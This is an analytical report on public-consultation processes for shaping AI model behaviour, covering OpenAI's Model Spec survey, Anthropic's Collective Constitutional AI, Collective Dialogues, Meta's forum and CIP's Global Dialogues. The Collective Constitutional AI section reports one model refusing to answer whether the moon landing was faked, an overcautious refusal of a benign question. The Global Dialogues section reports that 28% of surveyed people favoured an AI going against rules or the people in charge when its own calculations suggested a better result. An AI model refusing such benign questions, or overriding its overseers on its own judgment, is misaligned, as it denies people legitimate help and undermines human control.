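Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

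OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking's rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. It was lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data that included human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. So part of the agreement may have come from that training instead of the text of the Spec. If OpenAI compared the responses in pairs, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time.

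### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. The ranking model then applied the revised Spec to test whether its rankings agreed with participants more often. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

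The researcher could pick up things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so OpenAI expected this approach to work less well as it consulted more people.

OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to participants. Someone who preferred a blunt answer to one question about vaccines might not want a general rule favoring blunt answers, and OpenAI conceded that it would have to ask people directly to be sure. Rappler's pilot apparently had the same weakness.

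OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from a company that sells access to AI models, describes how three of the proposals fared.

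| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Declined, because of the risk of large-scale targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred, pending more research and product work |

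OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing the tailored political content. A letter written to persuade one undecided voter may seem harmless, but a campaign could do harm by sending different letters to a million voters. Participants judged one response at a time, and OpenAI noted that its study hadn't asked them to consider such wider effects.

OpenAI could have run a second round that described the mass campaign to participants and repeated the question. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI could have refused with their support; otherwise, refusing would have meant overruling people who knew its objection. OpenAI stopped after one round, so it never learned whether its reason would persuade the public.

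### Criteria from the crowd

OpenAI released the survey data, and in January 2026 its researchers published another dataset from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiles around 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. The researchers prepared some of the criteria in advance, and participants wrote the rest.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for the response was to include Islamic context explaining why people there accept the practice, while another was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For this prompt, that version omits the Islamic context and keeps the criteria for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender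 equality and simple analogies.

Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. Participants also never saw each other's criteria. Someone who knew rural Senegal could add a criterion but couldn't persuade others that it mattered. In Polis, other people could at least have voted on it.

The longer version gives individual authors more influence. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

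Weight = average rating × ⁴√(number of raters)

If 16 people rate a criterion at +5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that only its author rated, at the maximum of +10, has the same weight. This helps an unusual concern survive, but it also lets one enthusiastic person count as much as 16 moderate supporters.

To check the scores, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 from 31 countries who hadn't taken part before, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the higher-scoring answer won about 75% of the time. The scores therefore predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

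Hitzig and colleagues also scored several GPT-5 models, which generally met about two of the four criteria in the shorter version. They present the scores as a measure of the gap between a model's behavior and the preferences of the people surveyed. They warn that a higher score isn't always better, for example when participants' preferences conflict with safety. OpenAI can now see such gaps more clearly but has no obligation to close them.

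### Tracing a change back to the pilots

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) said the company was still investing in collective alignment. It attributed many changes to the Spec to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

It's unclear whether Collective Alignment still exists as a separate team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, published in February 2026, concerns a different team, of seven people, that promoted the company's mission. The Next Web lists two other teams that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Even if the work on public input has continued under another name, a promise that depends on one team can easily be dropped when the company reorganizes.

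OpenAI's accounts of this later work don't attribute any change in a model to Rappler, Recursive Public or Inclusive.AI. They also don't describe using the pilots' prototypes, such as Rappler's chat room or Inclusive.AI's voting tokens, to steer a model. Like Rappler's pilot, the 2025 survey collected people's reasons in their own words and combined AI with human analysis. But many researchers work like this, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

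The pilots may still have influenced how OpenAI's staff think about public input, but that would be harder to demonstrate than a change to a product. Inclusive.AI's ballot offered specific changes to DALL·E, and OpenAI could have built the most popular one into a test version and shown participants pictures from before and after. For Recursive Public, OpenAI could have listed the statements with the most agreement and said which ones it accepted.

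Tracing participants' influence gets harder as the Spec changes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October 2026 revision that reorganized the document around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. A sentence that participants influenced in 2025 may since have moved, changed meaning or disappeared. OpenAI could keep a public record that links each change to the input behind it and notes when a later version reverses that change.

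Rappler's pilot has the clearest link to policy of the three, though the policies were not OpenAI's. According to Rappler, local governments in the Philippines drew up policies after consulting people through aiDialogue.

### How much power did participants have?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) grades public processes by how much of a decision the organization in charge has handed over. The grades, called Democracy Levels, are modeled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the car. Flynn Devine, who worked on Recursive Public, is a co-author.

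The table applies the six levels to a rule on how an image generator should draw nurses.

| Level | What the public does | What happens to the rule on nurses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes it alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the company asks | The company interprets the advice and writes the rule |
| L2 | Writes a usable rule | It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
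| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply it if it is feasible and answers the question set |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A new process begins, for example, before every new image model |
| L5 | Also controls the system for making decisions | Public bodies can change when and how these processes take place |

By these definitions, the three pilots reached L1 at most. Rappler's policy ideas needed experts to turn them into rules, and OpenAI could interpret them as it liked. Nobody had to act on the agenda that Recursive Public's participants set, though setting an agenda may sound like L4 or L5. Inclusive.AI's ballot came closest to L2 in form because it offered specific options, but L2 also requires a commitment to adopt the winner unless the company can justify a veto, and the ballot carried no such commitment.

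The pilots arguably belong at L0, because an L1 process has to inform a decision, and no decision about a model is known to have drawn on any of the three. It may be fairer to call them prototypes of L1 processes. The 2025 survey fits L1 more clearly, because OpenAI used it to revise the Spec.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at L1 too, although Anthropic used one clause from that public process to train a model it then released. The level depends on what an organization commits to, so a company can act on some advice and still be at L1. To reach L2, Anthropic would have needed to decide in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them.

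vTaiwan's Uber consultation would probably also be at L1, since ministers could have ignored it. Yet it had far more effect than the pilots. Taiwanese voters could punish a government that held a public consultation and then dismissed the result, while people in Manila or Dhaka can't vote OpenAI's executives out of office. A company without that kind of pressure needs a firmer commitment to give its participants comparable influence.

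### The argument over advisory processes

A good reason to keep the pilots advisory is that their methods weren't ready for binding decisions. If Rappler's process had been binding, a transcript that lost the word "not" could have produced a rule that participants opposed. A binding token vote could have let four or five people in an Inclusive.AI group change DALL·E for everyone. Ovadya and colleagues warn that committing to the results of a poor process can lock in a poor decision. They list the qualities a process needs before anyone commits to its results, including representative and well-informed participants, resistance to manipulation, and records that outsiders can understand.

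Advisory processes also let a company and the public learn how to work together while mistakes still do little harm. Ovadya and colleagues think that taking on too much at once can backfire. A company that had to follow its first public vote might never hold another if the result was bad.

Advice can also put pressure on a company. If OpenAI publishes what people wanted and then refuses it, critics have evidence that the company and the public disagree. Tailored political content is an example, because nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the disagreement if the company had decided alone.

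One criticism of public input processes is that a company can gain credit from them without giving anything up. It chooses the question, the participants and the method, and it can announce any support for its policy but keep the policy even if people disagree. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 survey opens with the finding that people worldwide largely agreed with the Spec. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst whose work Ovadya and colleagues draw on, made a similar complaint about city planning in 1969. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing assured citizens that officials would take their views into account.

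Participants give their time and may overestimate their influence. Inclusive.AI's participants probably did when they expected the researchers to use their contributions in the model's final design. A successful consultation could also weaken the case for regulation if legislators come to believe that the public already has a say.

This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply equally to every advisory process. OpenAI openly presented the grant program as an experiment, and it did change some of the Spec's wording after the 2025 survey. The criticism is stronger now than in 2023, when it was reasonable to say that the methods needed testing before anyone could rely on them. OpenAI has since run its own international consultation and built tools to analyze the results, but its staff still make the final decision, with no public rule on when they may overrule participants. The Decoder's *Sam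 Altman outlines five principles* reports that OpenAI's chief executive said democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should decide about AI. The Decoder finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

Moving to L2 would be a modest test of OpenAI's sincerity. The company could keep its veto but publish the grounds for using it before the consultation, such as illegality or a serious safety risk. It would then have to answer each proposal by a fixed date. A binding decision could also be limited, since Ovadya and colleagues allow for an L3 decision that covers one subject and expires after two years. OpenAI could begin with a question where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as whether its image generator shows several pictures by default.

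Governments could also pressure companies to act on public input when they won't commit to it themselves. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would receive three months of training and then choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. To be eligible for federal contracts, a company would have to train models on one of the three chosen.

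Under this plan, the public's choice would have consequences whether or not the company wanted to listen. But only Americans would sit on the council. Frazier expects the council's influence to spread beyond government contracts because other customers would probably prefer models that meet the same standard. If he is right, people in Iloilo could use a model whose constitution Americans had chosen. The Philippine government could set its own conditions for the models it buys, but its contracts are worth much less to OpenAI, which might forgo them.

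## Comparison with US-only pilots and later multi-country exercises

Frazier's council would let Americans choose principles for AI models that people in other countries also use. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried something similar on a small scale in 2023. They asked about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the answers.

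### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to choose answers that fit a list of written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing Anthropic's list with one from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They didn't expect the filter to distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% hadn't, so the sample represented Americans who followed the subject at least a little.

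Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill. For example, the moderators rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Anthropic could in principle have built a reporting tool, but the public could choose only among things the training method could already deliver.

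Polis sorted the voters into groups of 708 and 386, which total more than the stated number of participants. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, a Polis score equal to the product of the estimated agreement rates in each group. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they included scored 0.723. Because agreement in a group can't exceed 100%, every chosen statement must have had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups.

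*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This understates the effect of the cutoff, which let the smaller group block statements that the larger one liked. But the criticism does apply to minorities that are too small or scattered to form a Polis group. If 2% of each group were blind, and every blind participant rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.96, as high as any statement in the actual vote.

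The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a relatively large improvement on disability. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

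Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They saw a small difference in harm, but the paper labels that score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. The text suggests that raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means the preferred model would win about 53% of comparisons.

The public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't express political opinions the way they do. A company that trained a model to imitate the average American or Filipino might therefore be ignoring what those people want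 from a chatbot.

These tests show that a new constitution changed the model's behavior, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions for AI models, noted that this still hadn't been investigated. The experiment still went further than the three pilots, none of which led to a trained model.

### The Collective Dialogues guidelines

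Collective Dialogues, one of OpenAI's ten grant teams, tested its guidelines on the public more thoroughly but didn't train a model. The guidelines covered how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports three rounds with American participants.

For each subject, 250 to 300 people read background material on the Remesh platform, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so the software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest. It then looked for answers that had high support even in the demographic group that liked them least. GPT-4 turned these answers into draft clauses, which experts revised. Another 250 to 300 people commented on the revised version, and about 1,000 more voted on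 the final text.

| Guidelines | Overall support | Support in the least favorable demographic group | Cost of recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | $9,544 |

All three sets had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This is most impressive for vaccines, which the team chose because they strongly divide Americans.

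But some of the clauses were fairly easy to support. Under one, the AI should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when they conflict. People who distrust vaccines may like that rule because it puts less trust in the companies, and people who trust vaccines may like it because it favors science, but they could still disagree about what a chatbot should tell a parent who asks whether to vaccinate a child. Support also rose each time the team had people review the clauses one by one and then repeated the question, so people who saw only the finished guidelines might support them less.

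Both American projects had a big advantage over the three pilots because they defined a population and recruited people to match it. If 78% of a census-balanced sample supports the vaccine guidelines, readers know roughly whose opinion that is, which is much harder to tell with Recursive Public's self-selected international cohort, which was 52% British. Konya and colleagues also put the finished text to a vote, whereas Rappler didn't report a vote on its 95 ideas.

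Recruiting participants for each Collective Dialogues round cost about a tenth of a standard OpenAI grant, so money doesn't explain the difference. The US pilots benefited from the country's detailed census figures, large online survey panels and dominant language. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only for publics that are mostly online and comfortable with technology, and left recruiting a global sample to future work.

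### What an American sample couldn't test

The guidelines on wars and conflicts show the limits of consulting people in only one country. One clause prohibits AI from producing fake news reports or fake statements by world leaders about a conflict. Most people who live with war are outside the United States and had no vote on this clause. They might have agreed with it, but they might also have wanted a rule on whether a chatbot should reveal the location of a shelter.

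A US-only sample also makes it harder to study disagreement over which country's law an AI system should follow. A team could have tested a limited version of this question within the United States, since states have very different abortion laws, but the states share a constitution and federal courts. Recursive Public's youth cohort considered countries whose laws don't respect human rights, and voted 195 to 74 against having ChatGPT follow such laws.

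Both American projects took typed input, apparently in English, so neither could have run into the transcription errors that affected Rappler's spoken sessions.

Party politics would be another difficulty. Konya and colleagues could look for agreement between Democrats and Republicans because people were willing to name their party. In Inclusive.AI, about 16% of participants declined to do so, and most of them were from the Global South. If supporters of a persecuted opposition party hide their affiliation, the software can't check whether they accept a rule, and it might report broad agreement that covers only the parties people feel safe naming.

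American participants were also judging American companies, which their own Congress can regulate, while a Filipino who distrusts OpenAI has no such remedy. The three pilots give reasons to expect distrust of a foreign company, but none compared a foreign sponsor with a local one, so they didn't isolate that distrust. An organizer could tell a random half of participants that the results would go to an American company and the other half that they would go to a national university, provided both statements were true. Any large difference in turnout or answers would probably come from the sponsor.

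### Meta's forum in four countries

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a weekend of discussions about chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part. Another 1,108 formed a control group that answered the same surveys but didn't join the discussions.

Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals, then discussed them in small video groups in their own language. Software gave people turns to speak, encouraged quiet participants and stepped in when someone was rude. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts. Participants in every country gave the event an average rating of at least 8 out of 10, so people can value a discussion moderated by software, at least when they are talking to other people.

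The control group lets the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Brazilian participants' average support fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the Brazilian control group's rose by 0.09. Taking part therefore lowered support by an estimated average of about 1.15 points.

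The researchers made 144 such comparisons, covering 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 were statistically significant. If the event had changed nothing, chance would have produced about seven. So the discussions changed opinions, though usually on a minority of the proposals.

Some proposals asked where a chatbot should get its perspectives. The table shows support before and after the event.

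| Perspectives a chatbot should use | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National organizations, whatever their human rights record | 53.5% → 43.7% | 28.3% → 30.0% | 34.5% → 34.4% | 35.3% → 38.7% |
| National organizations, unless they conflict with human rights | 53.4% → 61.3% | 57.5% → 70.4% | 59.5% → 68.1% | 51.4% → 62.4% |
| International organizations, even if they conflict with local views | 70.0% → 62.4% | 64.5% → 62.7% | 47.1% → 55.1% | 52.0% → 54.8% |

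The first two proposals are nearly the same except for the condition about human rights. Recursive Public's vote had no comparable pair. In Germany, the condition doubled support even before the discussions. In Brazil, it initially made no difference, but by the end the two versions were almost 18 points apart. The Brazilian control group's ratings changed too, and the researchers can't clearly attribute this shift to the discussions.

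The evidence is stronger on international organizations. Compared with the control groups, average support fell by about half a point in Brazil and rose by about half a point in Spain. The gap in support between the two countries shrank from about 23 percentage points to 7. But opinions didn't converge on every subject. Support for making chatbots humanlike rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell from 42% to 40% in Germany.

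Meta would have missed very little about views on consent by asking only Americans. At least 78% of participants in each country ended up in favor of using past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them. Similarly, between 73% and 78% in each country wanted chatbots to offer friendship but not romance.

After the discussions, 65% of participants in Brazil, 59% in Spain, 43% in the United States and 32% in Germany supported using people's online activity to personalize answers. A US-only sample would have misled Meta about majority opinion in Brazil and Spain. Before the event, 78% of Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 50% of Americans.

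Brazilians weren't obviously suspicious of foreign technology, either. After the discussions, 77% of them supported a proposal that chatbots "draw perspectives from the country in which they were created", the highest share of the four countries. This is weak evidence because the wording is ambiguous. If "they" refers to the chatbots, the proposal could mean using American perspectives in Brazil, but "they" might also refer to the perspectives.

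Meta chose the countries, all of which had many Meta users. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about 9% of them took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider the results generalizable to each country's population. This claim is too strong, because the online panels left out people who never use the internet. Brazil was the only country from the Global South, and all four discussions used languages that software handles well.

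The researchers accurately call the event "four independent deliberations", since Brazilians and Germans, for example, never had to explain their views on privacy to each other.

### Global Dialogues

CIP has since tried to consult many more countries at once through Global Dialogues, which it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 after a pilot phase. Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, supplies the participants and says each round brings together 1,000 people from more than 70 countries.

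The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the organization's work in 2025, reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. Six dialogues of 1,000 people would total only 6,000, so some dialogues must have been larger or the total must include other people.

A thousand people from 70 countries averages about 14 per country. That many people is enough to estimate opinion across the whole sample, or perhaps in large regions, but not in the Philippines or Kenya. CIP's review mentions AI translation but doesn't give the number of languages used in the dialogues. Someone who spoke only Cebuano might have been unable to join, or might have had to rely on an unchecked translation.

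The review reports similar concerns across cultures, including fairness, misinformation and the right to an explanation. In one dialogue, 28% thought an AI system should go against existing rules or the people in charge when its own calculations pointed to a better result. Forty-seven percent said that talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that nearly one in five people considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. Because everyone answered online, these figures may overstate how comfortable people worldwide are with AI.

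CIP says that Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa used them for reports and purchasing plans. In the review, CIP doesn't name a model or policy that changed as a result. The data are public, and OpenAI hosted an event for the winners of a competition to build things with the data.

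For 2026, CIP planned to add countries in the Global South, publish an annual index of trust in AI, and survey the same participants over time. The repeated surveys would be especially useful because OpenAI's grant teams had found that opinions could change from one day to the next.

CIP has done more work on language in a separate project in India. It worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organization that gives people paid digital work, to collect over 25,000 questions in 11 languages on subjects such as health and farming. Workers then judged AI models' answers more than 100,000 times. In Sri Lanka, CIP and local groups tested models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details.

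These tests reveal problems that an opinion survey would miss. A Sri Lankan voter doesn't need a view on AI governance to notice that a chatbot can't explain how to vote in her town. But developers can't learn from a test of answers what to do when people disagree about a rule, so it doesn't replace a consultation.

The published accounts of the Meta forum and Global Dialogues don't describe a test for whether participants were afraid to state political views. Survey researchers can reduce the risk that fear distorts answers by having each participant secretly flip a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so true support is about 20%. Nobody can tell what any individual thinks. The method needs large samples, though, and participants have to believe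 that it protects them.

### Who is the global public?

Even with perfect recruitment and translation, an organizer would still have to decide how to combine answers from different countries. Konya and colleagues list "Humanity" as one public their process could represent, but an organizer could turn humanity's opinions into a rule in several ways.

The organizer could count everyone in the world equally, look for rules that people in every country accept, or let each country decide separately. In an invented example with three countries and one billion people, Rule X lets chatbots joke about religion unless the user objects, and Rule Y lets them do so only if the user asks.

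| | Country A (700 million) | Country B (200 million) | Country C (100 million) | Support among everyone | Support in the least favorable country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 90% | 30% | 20% | 71% | 20% |
| Rule Y | 60% | 65% | 70% | 62% | 60% |

If everyone counts equally, rule X wins by 71% to 62%. If the organizer chooses the rule with the most support in the country that likes it least, rule Y wins by 60% to 20%. If each country decides separately, country A gets rule X and the other two get rule Y.

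The argument for counting everyone equally is that a person's opinion shouldn't matter more because she lives in a small country. Equal counting would also greatly reduce American influence, since Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. But a few populous countries could impose rules that most people elsewhere reject, as country A does in the example.

Looking for agreement across countries prevents that, but it can give small countries a veto. Suppose a third rule had 95% support in countries A and B and 35% in country C. It would have 89% support overall and still lose to rule Y. That may be acceptable for a rule about religious jokes, but it is much less acceptable if the rule says chatbots should treat women as men's equals and country C objects because it thinks they shouldn't. A national percentage can also hide a minority, such as gay people whose neighbors want a chatbot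 to condemn them.

This approach also needs a large sample in every country. If 70% of people in every country support a rule and an organizer asks 14 people in each of 70 countries, there is about a 90% chance that fewer than half of the 14 will support it in at least one country. The organizer could mistake this sampling error for a national objection and drop a popular rule. To avoid this, Global Dialogues would have to combine countries into regions or recruit far more people.

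Sometimes a company has to act even though no rule has wide support. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their search for common ground doesn't directly handle such cases. They suggest that an organizer might then count approval across the whole population, which would bring back the risk that large groups outvote small ones.

Separate national processes ease many practical problems. People can use their own language and discuss laws they know, and an elected government may be accountable for the result. Chile has already involved the public in AI policy. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) lists this case alongside international citizens' assemblies.

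However, people may not trust their politicians to speak for them. In Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This reflects poorly on the officials who would represent them in a global negotiation, though it doesn't mean participants would want an AI to govern them. The problem is worse in countries without free elections. Some effects of AI also cross borders. A national rule against helping people make weapons does little to protect people if the same model provides that help in a neighboring country.

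The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarizes a proposal to connect local and national assemblies with global institutions. International bodies would create "docking points" where they had to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. People could then hold discussions in their own languages and still influence decisions that no country can make alone. The proposal leaves open what happens when assemblies disagree, so the global body would still need a way to combine their answers.

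The right approach probably depends on the question. It makes sense for each country to decide how a chatbot advises on local customs. A shared minimum standard is better for human rights and dangerous uses, and agreement across countries is a sensible way to choose defaults for the questions in between. Someone would have to decide which approach applies to each question, and at present the AI company usually does.

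### The balance of power

Critics of these exercises argue that including more countries doesn't change who makes the decisions. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organizer invites people to take part without giving them power or following through. They describe four levels of public involvement in AI and place company-led processes only one level above using a product, because the company keeps control of the model's behavior and training data.

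The international exercises fit this criticism quite well. Meta chose the countries for its forum, and participants could only give opinions. CIP lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. All of them can decide which findings to use, though these ties don't show that any of them influenced the findings. The Indian tests pay workers and could improve answers for millions of people, but they may also help foreign companies sell better products in India without giving Indians more control over them.

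If OpenAI had recruited 100,000 people instead of 1,000 for its 2025 consultation, it would have known their preferences more precisely, but it would have been just as free to reject those preferences.

Supporters of participation can reply that others besides companies can use the results. The Citizens Track summary argues that public involvement makes institutions harder for powerful interests to capture. It also calls for communities to learn to audit AI systems and take part in local decisions, so that they have some power when a company ignores them. CIP makes a similar case for its tests, which it says have given the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments to use in oversight and purchasing.

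This reply is convincing where someone outside the company can act on the evidence, but weaker for questions of value. A health ministry that knows a chatbot gives bad advice in Hindi can refuse to buy it, even if the company disputes the test. But a ministry can't make OpenAI adopt a different default on women's rights by publishing a survey, unless it is also prepared to regulate the company or refuse its products.

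Global institutions could help, but they are at an early stage. The United Nations now has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, unrelated to CIP's similarly named project. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first one had 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, said that institutions still had to follow up on it.

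Smaller countries could gain some influence without waiting for a global agreement. Sri Lanka's contracts may be too small to make an American company improve its election answers, but several governments could adopt the same test and refuse to buy models that fail it.
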